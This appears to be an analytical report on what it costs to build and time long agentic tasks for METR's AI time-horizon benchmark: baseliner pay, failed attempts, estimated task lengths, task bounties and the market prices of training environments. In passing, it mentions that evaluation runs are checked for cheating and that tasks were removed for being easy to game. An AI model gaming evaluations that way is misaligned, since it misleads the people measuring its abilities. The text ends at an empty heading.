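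These errors matter beyond METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting METR's graph of horizons as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The horizons have also grown quickly. The longest in the 2025 study was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks.

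### What METR's baselines cost

The 2025 study uses 807 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. The other 249 attempts were at the shortest tasks, and 236 succeeded. Of the 169 tasks counted, 148 have human baselines, and the researchers estimated the times for the other 21, all from HCAST.

In a comment on the critique *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus more on task bounties and baselining infrastructure. The researcher explained that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable, because good tasks are so expensive to create.

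Dividing $150,000 by the published counts gives rough unit costs. METR's own staff made the 249 attempts at the shortest tasks in at most a couple of hours in total, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558 attempts. The 82 longer tasks in the table are the 148 tasks with baselines minus the 66 shortest.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $150,000 / 2,529 hours | $59 |
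| Length of an attempt | 2,529 hours / 558 attempts | 4.5 hours |
| Cost per attempt | $150,000 / 558 attempts | $269 |
| Attempts per success | 558 / 286 | 1.95 |
| Cost per success | $150,000 / 286 successes | $524 |
| Cost per longer task with a baseline | $150,000 / 82 tasks | $1,829 |

The last figure is about five times the estimated $340 for reviewing an accepted task in SWE-bench Verified. It corresponds to k·b in the bookkeeping identity, with about 6.8 attempts per task at $269 each. It is higher than the price of a few successful attempts because failed attempts cost money too. Getting m successes per task from people who each succeed with probability s requires paying for m/s attempts on average.

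These results are rough because the money and the hours may cover different sets of attempts. HCAST has 189 tasks, but the study uses only 97. If the $150,000 also paid for attempts at the others, or for attempts that METR later screened out, METR bought more than 2,529 hours and paid less than $59 for each. The hourly cost could also be higher, because "over $150,000" is a lower bound and may leave out the time METR's staff spent reviewing recordings.

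The attempt counts don't quite match either. An appendix to the 2025 study gives the same 286 successes but only about 460 attempts, for HCAST alone. The other 98 or so may be RE-Bench attempts, which have no pass mark and so can't fail in the same sense. If so, people needed about 1.6 HCAST attempts per success, not 1.95. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic study that reuses METR's data, gives a 61% success rate for HCAST, which also works out to about 1.6 attempts per success.

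Averages leave out the tasks that produce no usable time. In the same HCAST figures, only 110 of the 189 tasks had a successful baseline. If people succeed on half their attempts, all four attempts will fail on 6% of tasks, and if they succeed on one in five, all four will fail on 41%. METR spends over $1,000 on each of these tasks without getting a time.

### What failed attempts say about a task

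METR leaves failed attempts out of a task's human time. Kwa and colleagues say that including them properly would require estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent on each task, which would take many more attempts. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as lacking the expertise for that task, getting bored or being interrupted.

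The pay scheme contributed to this. A baseliner who was stuck could often earn more by submitting a quick guess or giving up, then moving on to a task with a better chance of a bonus. The bonuses encouraged people to work fast, which helps produce clean time measurements, but discouraged them from persisting with hard tasks.

Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. The HCAST contributor illustrates this with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other takes 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. If baseliners stop after eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both have a geometric mean of about 4 hours. With unlimited time, the geometric means would be 4.8 and 39 hours. The difference appears only in the completion rates, since 78% of people finish the shorter task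 within eight hours and 7% finish the longer one.

Leaving out even one failed attempt can make a time estimate much too low. Suppose three people attempt a task, two finish after 2 and 4 hours, and the third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have finished eventually, the geometric mean for all three is at least the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

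Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end before every patient has died or recovered, treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. The usual methods assume that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. That may hold for someone who is interrupted, but a baseliner who stops because the task looks hopeless probably needed much longer than average, so the estimated time would still be too low. If the baseliner lacks the necessary expertise, the extra time may reflect the person more than the task.

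In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28 to 47%, so a horizon of 10 hours would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as the formula implies they would if most of the error is similar across task lengths.

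Kwa and colleagues fitted their time-horizon formula to the baseliners, the people METR paid to attempt the tasks, as if they were an AI system. This gave a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing AI systems with these imperfect human success rates still tracks progress towards human ability better than a fixed 50% target. When fewer than half the baseliners succeed on a task, a 50% target requires more of an AI system than people achieved. But if people failed because METR paid them poorly for persisting, comparing AI systems with them makes the systems look better than they are. Higher bonuses for long tasks would address this problem directly but raise the cost per attempt.

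### How many attempts a task needs

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks in METR's current set of 228 typically have about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, or about 66, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

Four attempts leave much uncertainty because people's times differ widely. According to ErnestScribbler, an error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If individual times vary by that factor, the geometric mean of n successful times varies by a factor of about 2.3^(1/√n). The table combines this with the rough cost of $520 per success.

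| Successful attempts | Typical error in the task's time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2.3 | $520 |
| 2 | Factor of 1.8 | $1,040 |
| 4 | Factor of 1.5 | $2,080 |
| 16 | Factor of 1.2 | $8,320 |

Going from four successes to 16 would add over $6,000 to the cost of a task. This would be a poor use of money for measuring a trend, because random errors on individual tasks largely cancel out over a set whose times range from seconds to many hours. METR found that adding random noise to the baseline times hardly changed its results. In the November reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the margins of error around horizons by only 14%.

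Adding tasks helps more than improving the timing, because tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, and even perfect timing wouldn't remove that variation. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take at least eight hours, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, even though METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

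A benchmark that reports individual task times, or compares an AI system with people on one particular task, needs more attempts per task because it can't rely on errors cancelling out.

### Who the baseliners are

The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this on five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix the issues and had contract baseliners attempt some of them. The maintainers scored the solutions as if reviewing them for merging.

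| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, needing changes before merging | 5.5 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, with minor faults | 18.6 |

The contractors were skilled, but they didn't know the codebase or some of its tools, such as DVC, a program for managing data. Four comparisons are too few for a reliable ratio, and the repository is a small and unusual sample. Still, even the smallest difference is much larger than the error from having only a few attempts per task.

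The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and a maintainer needed less than five minutes. Three models from 2024 attempted it about 30 times in total and never completed it, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for one that takes 93 minutes. The models' problem differed from the contractors', though, because the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

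METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. Such people are also the only ones that a benchmark covering many projects can easily hire and time. Maintainers take far less time per issue, but each knows only a few projects, so the benchmark would need a different maintainer for nearly every task.

Skill shortens recorded times, the opposite effect to missing context. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, and METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Recruiting through staff members' personal networks is quick and makes skills easier to check, but it produces a narrow group that may be more able or more motivated than the profession as a whole. Advertising openly would probably reach a wider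 range of people, but testing applicants would take more time.

A pool that is equally fast on every task changes all the horizons by the same factor and doesn't affect the trend. But if the best baseliners worked mainly on the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, and progress would look slower than it is, as in the example with k = 0.9. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the data needed. Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by assigning baseliners to tasks at random within their field, or by having a few people attempt both short and long tasks.

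### Where human time says little about AI difficulty

Human times are useful for measuring AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

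Each AI system has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all systems. If f is a straight line, this becomes a variant of METR's formula, also tried by METR, in which all systems share one slope β instead of each having its own.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, whether people need 3 minutes or 25. An AI system therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. On tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than a straight line by all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

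Time spent on overhead in short tasks may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Times in this range can therefore depend heavily on the length of the instructions. Paying for extra attempts would make the estimates more precise, but they would still include this overhead, which hardly affects AI systems.

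Nguyen and Fithian also found that the ability α alone, rescaled to METR's units, was almost identical to METR's horizons. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, likewise uses statistical estimates of ability without converting them into human time. A benchmark that only has to rank AI systems or show a trend may not need a full set of human times. A benchmark that reports results in hours does need human times, but a smaller number of good baselines spread over the whole range could provide much of what it needs.

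### Cheaper ways to estimate human time

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. They were already reading the issue, the tests and the solution, so the estimate took little extra work. But Kwa and colleagues found that for the easiest tasks, these estimates were lower than the times contract baseliners took. This exaggerates the difference between short and long tasks, so k is greater than 1 and horizons appear to double too quickly.

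The effect may be large. Over roughly the same period, horizons doubled every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks. If the estimates alone caused the difference, k would have to be about 2, so when one task takes four times as long as another, annotators would estimate that it takes 16 times as long. That seems unlikely, so other differences between the two sets of tasks probably contribute. A critic of METR's graph, replying to readers of the news site Transformer, objects that many other benchmarks used to support METR's trend also rely on annotators' guesses. If so, agreement among those benchmarks is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears.

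**Authors' trial runs.** When METR has no successful baseline for a task, it estimates the time from quality-checking runs, similar tasks with known times, and experts' judgement. The quality-checking runs are already part of construction, so they add almost no cost, but the people doing them may benefit from a particular result. The HCAST contributor had to recruit a tester for the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for both but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data lists the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

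In 2025 these estimates had little effect on the overall result. The contributor repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with baselines and found almost the same trend. One explanation is that AI systems nearly always failed the estimated tasks, so it made little difference whether METR recorded 10 hours or 18. The estimates will matter more once AI systems start solving long tasks. If authors exaggerate the hours for hard tasks, progress will look faster than it is. Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

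Using only measured times excludes much of the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* keeps just 96 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set, those from HCAST and RE-Bench with human baselines.

People who have done a piece of work can report how long it took, so nobody has to be paid to repeat it. For work on METR's own repository, the reported times ranged from 5 minutes to almost 4 hours. A larger METR study in late 2025 involved 57 developers, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out its data. METR acknowledges that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time reports were unreliable.

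Public competitions can provide records of much longer efforts. METR has estimated the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. The list of records shows when each improvement arrived and how much training time it saved. It doesn't show how many hours the contributors worked or what they tried without success, so those have to come from assumptions or interviews. Such an estimate costs far less than paying a team to repeat months of work, but it has a large margin of error.

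**Freelance records.** The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers reported that the original projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of about 11.5 hours and $200.

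Timing one new attempt at each of these projects would cost about $410,000 at METR's rate of $59 an hour, even if every attempt succeeded. That is nearly three times the lower bound on METR's total baselining spending. The freelance records include a completed example as well as a time for each project, so they also show that the project was possible.

Each project has only one completion time, reported by the freelancer rather than recorded. If freelancers differ as much as METR's baseliners, any one figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The records also leave out projects that a freelancer abandoned or a client rejected, so the times may be too short for the same reason that METR's are. The price, which averages about $22 per hour of work, isn't a good substitute for the hours either. METR notes that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer doesn't predict how often AI systems complete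 it.

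## How cost grows with the length of a task

Freelance records are attractive because collecting new timings of long tasks is so expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by METR staff, estimates that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million, about ten times the cost of the whole GPQA benchmark.

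That figure covers only baselines. In a broader version of the argument, the whole construction cost of a task rises at least in proportion to its length, so a forty-hour task would cost at least five times as much as an eight-hour one. In the bookkeeping identity, length clearly raises b, the cost of a timed attempt. It probably also raises v, the cost of checking a candidate, and lowers y, the yield. Its effect on authoring is much less clear.

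### Where length adds cost

At the same hourly wage, paying a person to finish a forty-hour task costs five times as much as paying them to finish an eight-hour task. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for baseliners, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and possibly more for very skilled people.

Longer tasks also seem to yield fewer usable human times. In Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task set METR introduced in January 2026, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%) have no measured human time. Nguyen and Fithian count about 66 unmeasured tasks in the whole set, which leaves about 40 among the 197 shorter tasks (about 20%).

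In a March 2026 note on the uncertainty in its estimates, METR explains that some tasks have no baseline because nobody succeeded, and others because nobody was asked or chose to try. METR also stops paying after eight hours, so its records can't show how often people would finish a forty-hour task given forty hours.

There is evidence that yield, the share of candidate tasks that pass screening, falls with length, at least for short tasks. SWE-bench candidates that reviewers expected to take more than an hour passed OpenAI's screening about a third as often as the quicker ones. Nobody has published a similar comparison between eight-hour and forty-hour tasks, and the trend may not continue at the same rate.

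The claim that fewer qualified people accept long tasks is plausible but has little data behind it. METR's advertisement asks contractors to complete at least 16 hours of part-time work by the end of January, which is enough for two eight-hour attempts but less than half of a forty-hour one. A skilled engineer with a full-time job can make two eight-hour attempts over a weekend but may need a week's leave for a forty-hour one. If METR had to raise its hourly rate to attract such people to longer tasks, the cost of an attempt would rise faster than the length of the task.

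Trial runs take longer too. METR tests each new AI system with six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in total. METR says these should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people check the results for cheating. Builders go through the same cycle of running, fixing and rerunning before they release a task.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent is five times faster, a trial takes 1.6 hours on a task that takes a person eight hours, and eight hours on one that takes a person forty. The builder can fix and rerun the shorter task several times in a working day, but the longer one only about once. Most of this delay is waiting, so it lengthens the schedule more than it raises labor costs.

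Tasks often need repair after release. When METR moved from its original set of 170 tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, together 32% of the original set. METR says the changes generally dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to game. These figures don't show whether long tasks need repair more often than short ones.

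The argument that cost grows with task length is weakest for authoring, because a task that takes a long time to do can be quick to write. Bercovich's instructions for installing Windows XP are brief, and "make this program as fast as possible" can take any number of hours. One contributor to METR's task set recalls making a task of about 20 hours in less time than that, and spending most of the effort on METR's required format and on recruiting and managing a tester. But OSWorld's multi-application tasks took about three times as long to build as its single-application tasks. When a task has many distinct steps, someone has to design and check each one.

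### METR's bounty

From February 2024, METR's task bounty paid outside authors a base price of three times what it would cost to have a professional do the task, so the payment rose with the task's length. For a ten-hour task and an engineer earning $100 an hour, the base price was $3,000. METR could add a bonus if a task covered a priority area, needed little set-up or was unlikely to be in an AI system's training data. A 50% bonus raised the $3,000 to $4,500.

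METR's guide for task authors later gave the rate as $300 for each hour the task would take a professional. METR had paid out over $100,000 by the time it stopped accepting submissions on 18 November 2024, and the guide doesn't explain why it stopped. At the base rate, $100,000 would pay for about 333 hours of task length, or 33 ten-hour tasks.

METR's $300 rate applied only to finished tasks, which had to include a test by someone other than the author. It paid $200 for a detailed specification and offered a 10% chance of $200 for an idea, regardless of the task's length. For a separate set of difficult debugging problems, it offered $60 for each hour an author spent preparing the problem, with a minimum of $200.

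The required test accounts for part of the $3,000 price. A tester who earns $100 an hour and takes ten hours on a ten-hour task would cost $1,000. The remaining $2,000 would pay the author for 20 hours at the same wage. The author also had to keep the task and its solution off the public web, and so could not publish it elsewhere.

The bounty shows what METR was willing to pay and some authors were willing to accept, but not that an author's own costs rose with length. At the base rate, the contributor who made a 20-hour task in under 20 hours would have been due $6,000. Paying the tester $100 an hour for 20 hours would leave $4,000, or more than $200 for each hour spent making the task. The rate therefore probably overstates the cost of authoring some long tasks.

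### An eight-hour and a forty-hour task

The following example adds the cost of baselining to the bounty. METR pays the base rate for each task and wants two successful human times for it. Baseliners earn $100 an hour, plus the full bonus of $150 an hour if they succeed. The example assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. The success rates are invented, although a 50% rate is close to the overall rate in METR's 2025 study.

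| | Eight-hour task, half succeed | Forty-hour task, half succeed | Forty-hour task, a quarter succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $2,400 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Attempts needed for two successes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hours of human work | 32 | 160 | 320 |
| Basic pay | $3,200 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| Bonuses | $2,400 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 |

If people succeed equally often on both tasks, the forty-hour task costs five times as much as the shorter one. If they succeed half as often on the forty-hour task, it costs seven times as much. The claim that cost rises more than proportionally therefore depends mainly on a success rate that can't be determined from METR's records.

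Under the same assumptions, with a success rate of one half, timing a 32-hour task would cost $22,400, and timing 50 of them would cost about $1.1 million. This agrees with the figure of over $1 million in the METR staff member's post. At $59 an hour, the rough average that METR's total baselining spending implies, timing the forty-hour task would cost about $9,400 instead of $28,000. The cost of timing the eight-hour task would fall by the same proportion.

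METR has avoided most of this expense by stopping payment after eight hours. Four eight-hour attempts at a forty-hour task cost $3,200 in basic pay and almost certainly all fail, so they produce no completion times. The effect of task length therefore appears in METR's data mostly as missing times rather than high spending.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these tasks with measured human times fell from six to five.

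The extra tasks helped at first, narrowing the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3–66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, about the same ratio as for Opus 4.5 before METR added the long tasks.

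The interval widened because the set had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. According to the METR staff member's post, Opus 4.6 succeeded on over 80% of the set, and the best systems could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen tasks. If a system still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there is little data to determine where its fitted success curve should fall to 50%.

With so few informative tasks, small changes can move the estimate a lot. METR's March note examines several for Opus 4.6:

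| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Treat all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks | Falls by 10–15% |
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |

The first result is counterintuitive because a better record on short tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve fitted by METR's formula shallower. Removing those failures steepens the curve, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. With more long tasks, the estimate would depend mostly on results near the 50% point and less on failures on ten-minute tasks.

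The second result comes almost entirely from RE-Bench's five eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. METR suspects this reflects real ability on optimisation problems, but a few tasks shouldn't be able to change a horizon by 40%.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. From 2023 onwards, horizons doubled every 165 days with the original set and every 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1. METR attributes the change mainly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

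METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls the new task set "nearly saturated" and says METR has to design longer tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks took people longer than 30 hours. A month earlier, Timothy B. Lee had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

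### METR's November 2026 suite

METR's next set of tasks appeared on 20 November 2026, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets, but most of the human completion times are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

METR paid skilled people to make some attempts at the coding and optimisation tasks, and AI systems usually matched or beat their results. Comparing results directly, as METR did with RE-Bench, can be cheaper than timing people until they succeed, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to match the AI system's result.

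The suite also includes tasks whose results no program can reliably check, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR to use. Staff have to mark every new attempt, which adds to the running cost. There are so few of these tasks that, as Faisal notes, it is hard to predict how quickly AI systems will improve on them.

METR reported a 27-hour horizon for the new tasks with checkable answers, well above the 16-hour limit of the earlier set. METR could therefore extend its measurements without timing people on most of the long tasks. The accuracy of the results depends much more on estimated times than it did in 2025, when nearly all the tasks AI systems could complete had measured times.

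### Joining short tasks together

Benchmark makers can avoid the cost of long tasks by assembling them from short ones. A benchmark maker with forty sound one-hour tasks could present them as a single forty-hour task at almost no extra cost.

METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many copies of an AI system, could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

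Scores on a joined task would also be hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds on each one-hour piece 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes all forty only 45% of the time. The joined task would therefore mostly measure whether the agent is about 98% reliable at one-hour work. One of METR's reasons for not reporting horizons at 99% reliability is that a few broken tasks could badly distort the results. Joined tasks have the same weakness. If one in ten short tasks is faulty, only about 1.5% of forty-task jobs will have no faulty piece.

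Benchmark makers could instead link the pieces, so that each step extends the program from the previous one. This would make the task genuinely long, because the agent's earlier decisions would affect its later work. But the grader for a later step would have to work with every reasonable design an agent might have chosen earlier, so much of the saving would disappear.

### Building as few tasks as possible

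METR also limited the cost of its 2025 study by building about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. This works well for measuring a trend, because each new AI system tested adds information about the same trend line.

Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting a set to a quarter of its size roughly doubles the error. One of the researchers made this point in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor had repeated the analysis using only the 32 HCAST tasks that nobody outside METR was known to have seen. The researcher expected the error to grow by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, with 32 tasks instead of 170. The smaller set also had no tasks easy enough for models from before 2023, which cut the period covered by two-thirds and multiplied the error in the trend by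 another three, for a total factor of 6.9.

By the same rule, halving the random error from 31 long tasks would take about 124 tasks, or 93 more. At the example's $40,000 for each forty-hour task, the additional tasks would cost about $3.7 million. Without human baselines, they would cost about $1.1 million at METR's bounty rate.

A small set of tasks remains useful only while AI systems succeed on some and fail on others. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only about a dozen could still distinguish between the best systems in early 2026. To measure the newest system precisely, evaluators have to keep adding very long tasks, which cost the most to build.

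### Estimating length instead of timing it

Skipping the timed attempts would remove most of the cost in the example. In its March note, METR measured how much accuracy would be lost without them, using tasks that had both an estimate and successful baselines. Its researchers had made the estimates first, so the measured times could be used to check them.

About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's typical human time, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. In the statistical model behind these figures, one timed attempt is about as informative as 1.8 independent estimates. Two successful attempts would reduce the error to about a factor of two. In the example, that improvement costs $28,000 for a forty-hour task, which is hard to justify if the only purpose is to place the task on a chart.

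Errors in the estimates don't always cancel out. The tasks that METR lists as longest probably include a disproportionate number of overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This would make the horizons of the strongest AI systems too long. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the task times and working backwards to what the horizons would be without any noise. This lowered the horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Ignoring people's failed attempts makes the horizons too short by a similar amount.

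A more serious problem is that the accuracy figures come almost entirely from shorter tasks. METR could check an estimate only against a measured completion time, which few long tasks have. An expert who accurately estimates a two-hour bug fix may be much worse at estimating a two-week project, where unexpected problems take up more of the time. METR's current data don't directly show whether its longest estimates are too high or too low.

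A small number of long baselines could help settle this. Timing two successful completions of each of five forty-hour tasks would cost about $140,000 under the example's assumptions, compared with $1.4 million for 50 tasks. With errors as large as those METR measured, five tasks would reliably reveal only systematic errors of about threefold or more. That is still a useful check on estimates that nobody has tested at this length.

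### Building time and the doubling of time horizons

The extra time it takes to build long tasks may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, so they grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) during the T months it takes to build a new set of tasks.

The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and assumes the trend continues. It also shows what a task at the new horizon would cost at METR's 2024 bounty rate, excluding baselines.

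| Time to build the set | Growth in horizon | Horizon at release | Bounty for one task of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | $14,000 |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | $26,000 |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours | $46,000 |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours | $82,000 |

A suite can realistically take months to build. TheAgentCompany took two months and OSWorld more than three, and most of their tasks were much shorter than a working day. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in late January 2026 and its next suite almost ten months later. At the current rate, horizons grow about 6.5-fold in that time. METR may have spent some of the interval on other work, so it doesn't show how long the new suite took to build.

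Timing people adds to the delay, because one person has to do a long task from start to finish. At 40 hours a week, a single attempt at a 272-hour task takes almost seven weeks. Several people can attempt the task at the same time, but if they all fail, a second round takes almost seven more weeks. Spending more money doesn't shorten an attempt much, and splitting the task among several people would change what the time measures.

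Builders can design tasks beyond the current frontier, but then they need to predict how fast AI systems will improve. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too low. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original median, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks. If a builder had planned in January for 24-hour tasks, many of them would have been too easy for the best systems by the end of the year.

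Tasks well beyond the frontier are still useful. By METR's formula with a slope of one, a system with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 272-hour task about 9% of the time. Eight runs would produce at least one success slightly more than half the time, so even a few such tasks could begin to separate strong systems before their horizons reach that length. But the builders would have to pay for the tasks a year early and would have few successful runs to help them find faulty instructions or graders.

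## What buyers pay for agentic tasks

Most of the demand for agentic tasks comes from AI companies, which use them to train their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A training task has the same parts as a test task, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, one environment can serve both purposes. An employee of one environment vendor estimated that the vendor gets 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks.

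These sales give agentic tasks a market price, which differs from their construction cost. The price includes the seller's margin and depends on order size, how urgently the buyer needs the tasks and whether competitors can buy them too.

### Reported prices

The employee's estimate comes from Barber and Denain, who asked 18 people about the trade in January 2026 for Epoch AI, nine in conversation and nine in writing. These people worked at sellers of environments, leading AI companies, and newer, smaller AI companies.

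| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price of $20,000 for a copy of a website. Sellers hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million, but OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

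A replica of a website or app can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website replica adds $100 to each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. A coding environment often holds a single task, so the task's price has to cover the environment too. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes some buyers who have their own environments and need the seller to write only the tools, rubrics and graders. A $200 task and a $2,000 task may therefore include quite different amounts of work.

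Reports from later in 2026 mostly cover the most expensive tasks. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded in July, puts the best software engineering tasks above $10,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees had also seen such prices for exceptional tasks, so this figure doesn't show that ordinary prices rose.

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November report on companies that sell training data, says that in China a record of how a user behaved in an application costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A step-by-step record of an office task can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These prices overlap with the American ones, but the records don't necessarily come with a working environment or a grader.

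According to bayesiansapien (2026), a summary of another writer's account of Chinese AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI are spending over $10 million on single environments. $10 million is 500 times the price of a replica website, and "environment" probably means different things in the two cases. Barber and Denain found that some people use the word for one container with one task and others for a large collection. At $2,000 per task, $10 million would buy 5,000 tasks.

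Estimates of total spending vary just as widely. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wing VC invested in Bespoke Labs, which sells environments, so Wing VC has a stake in the market's growth.

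### Working back from price to cost

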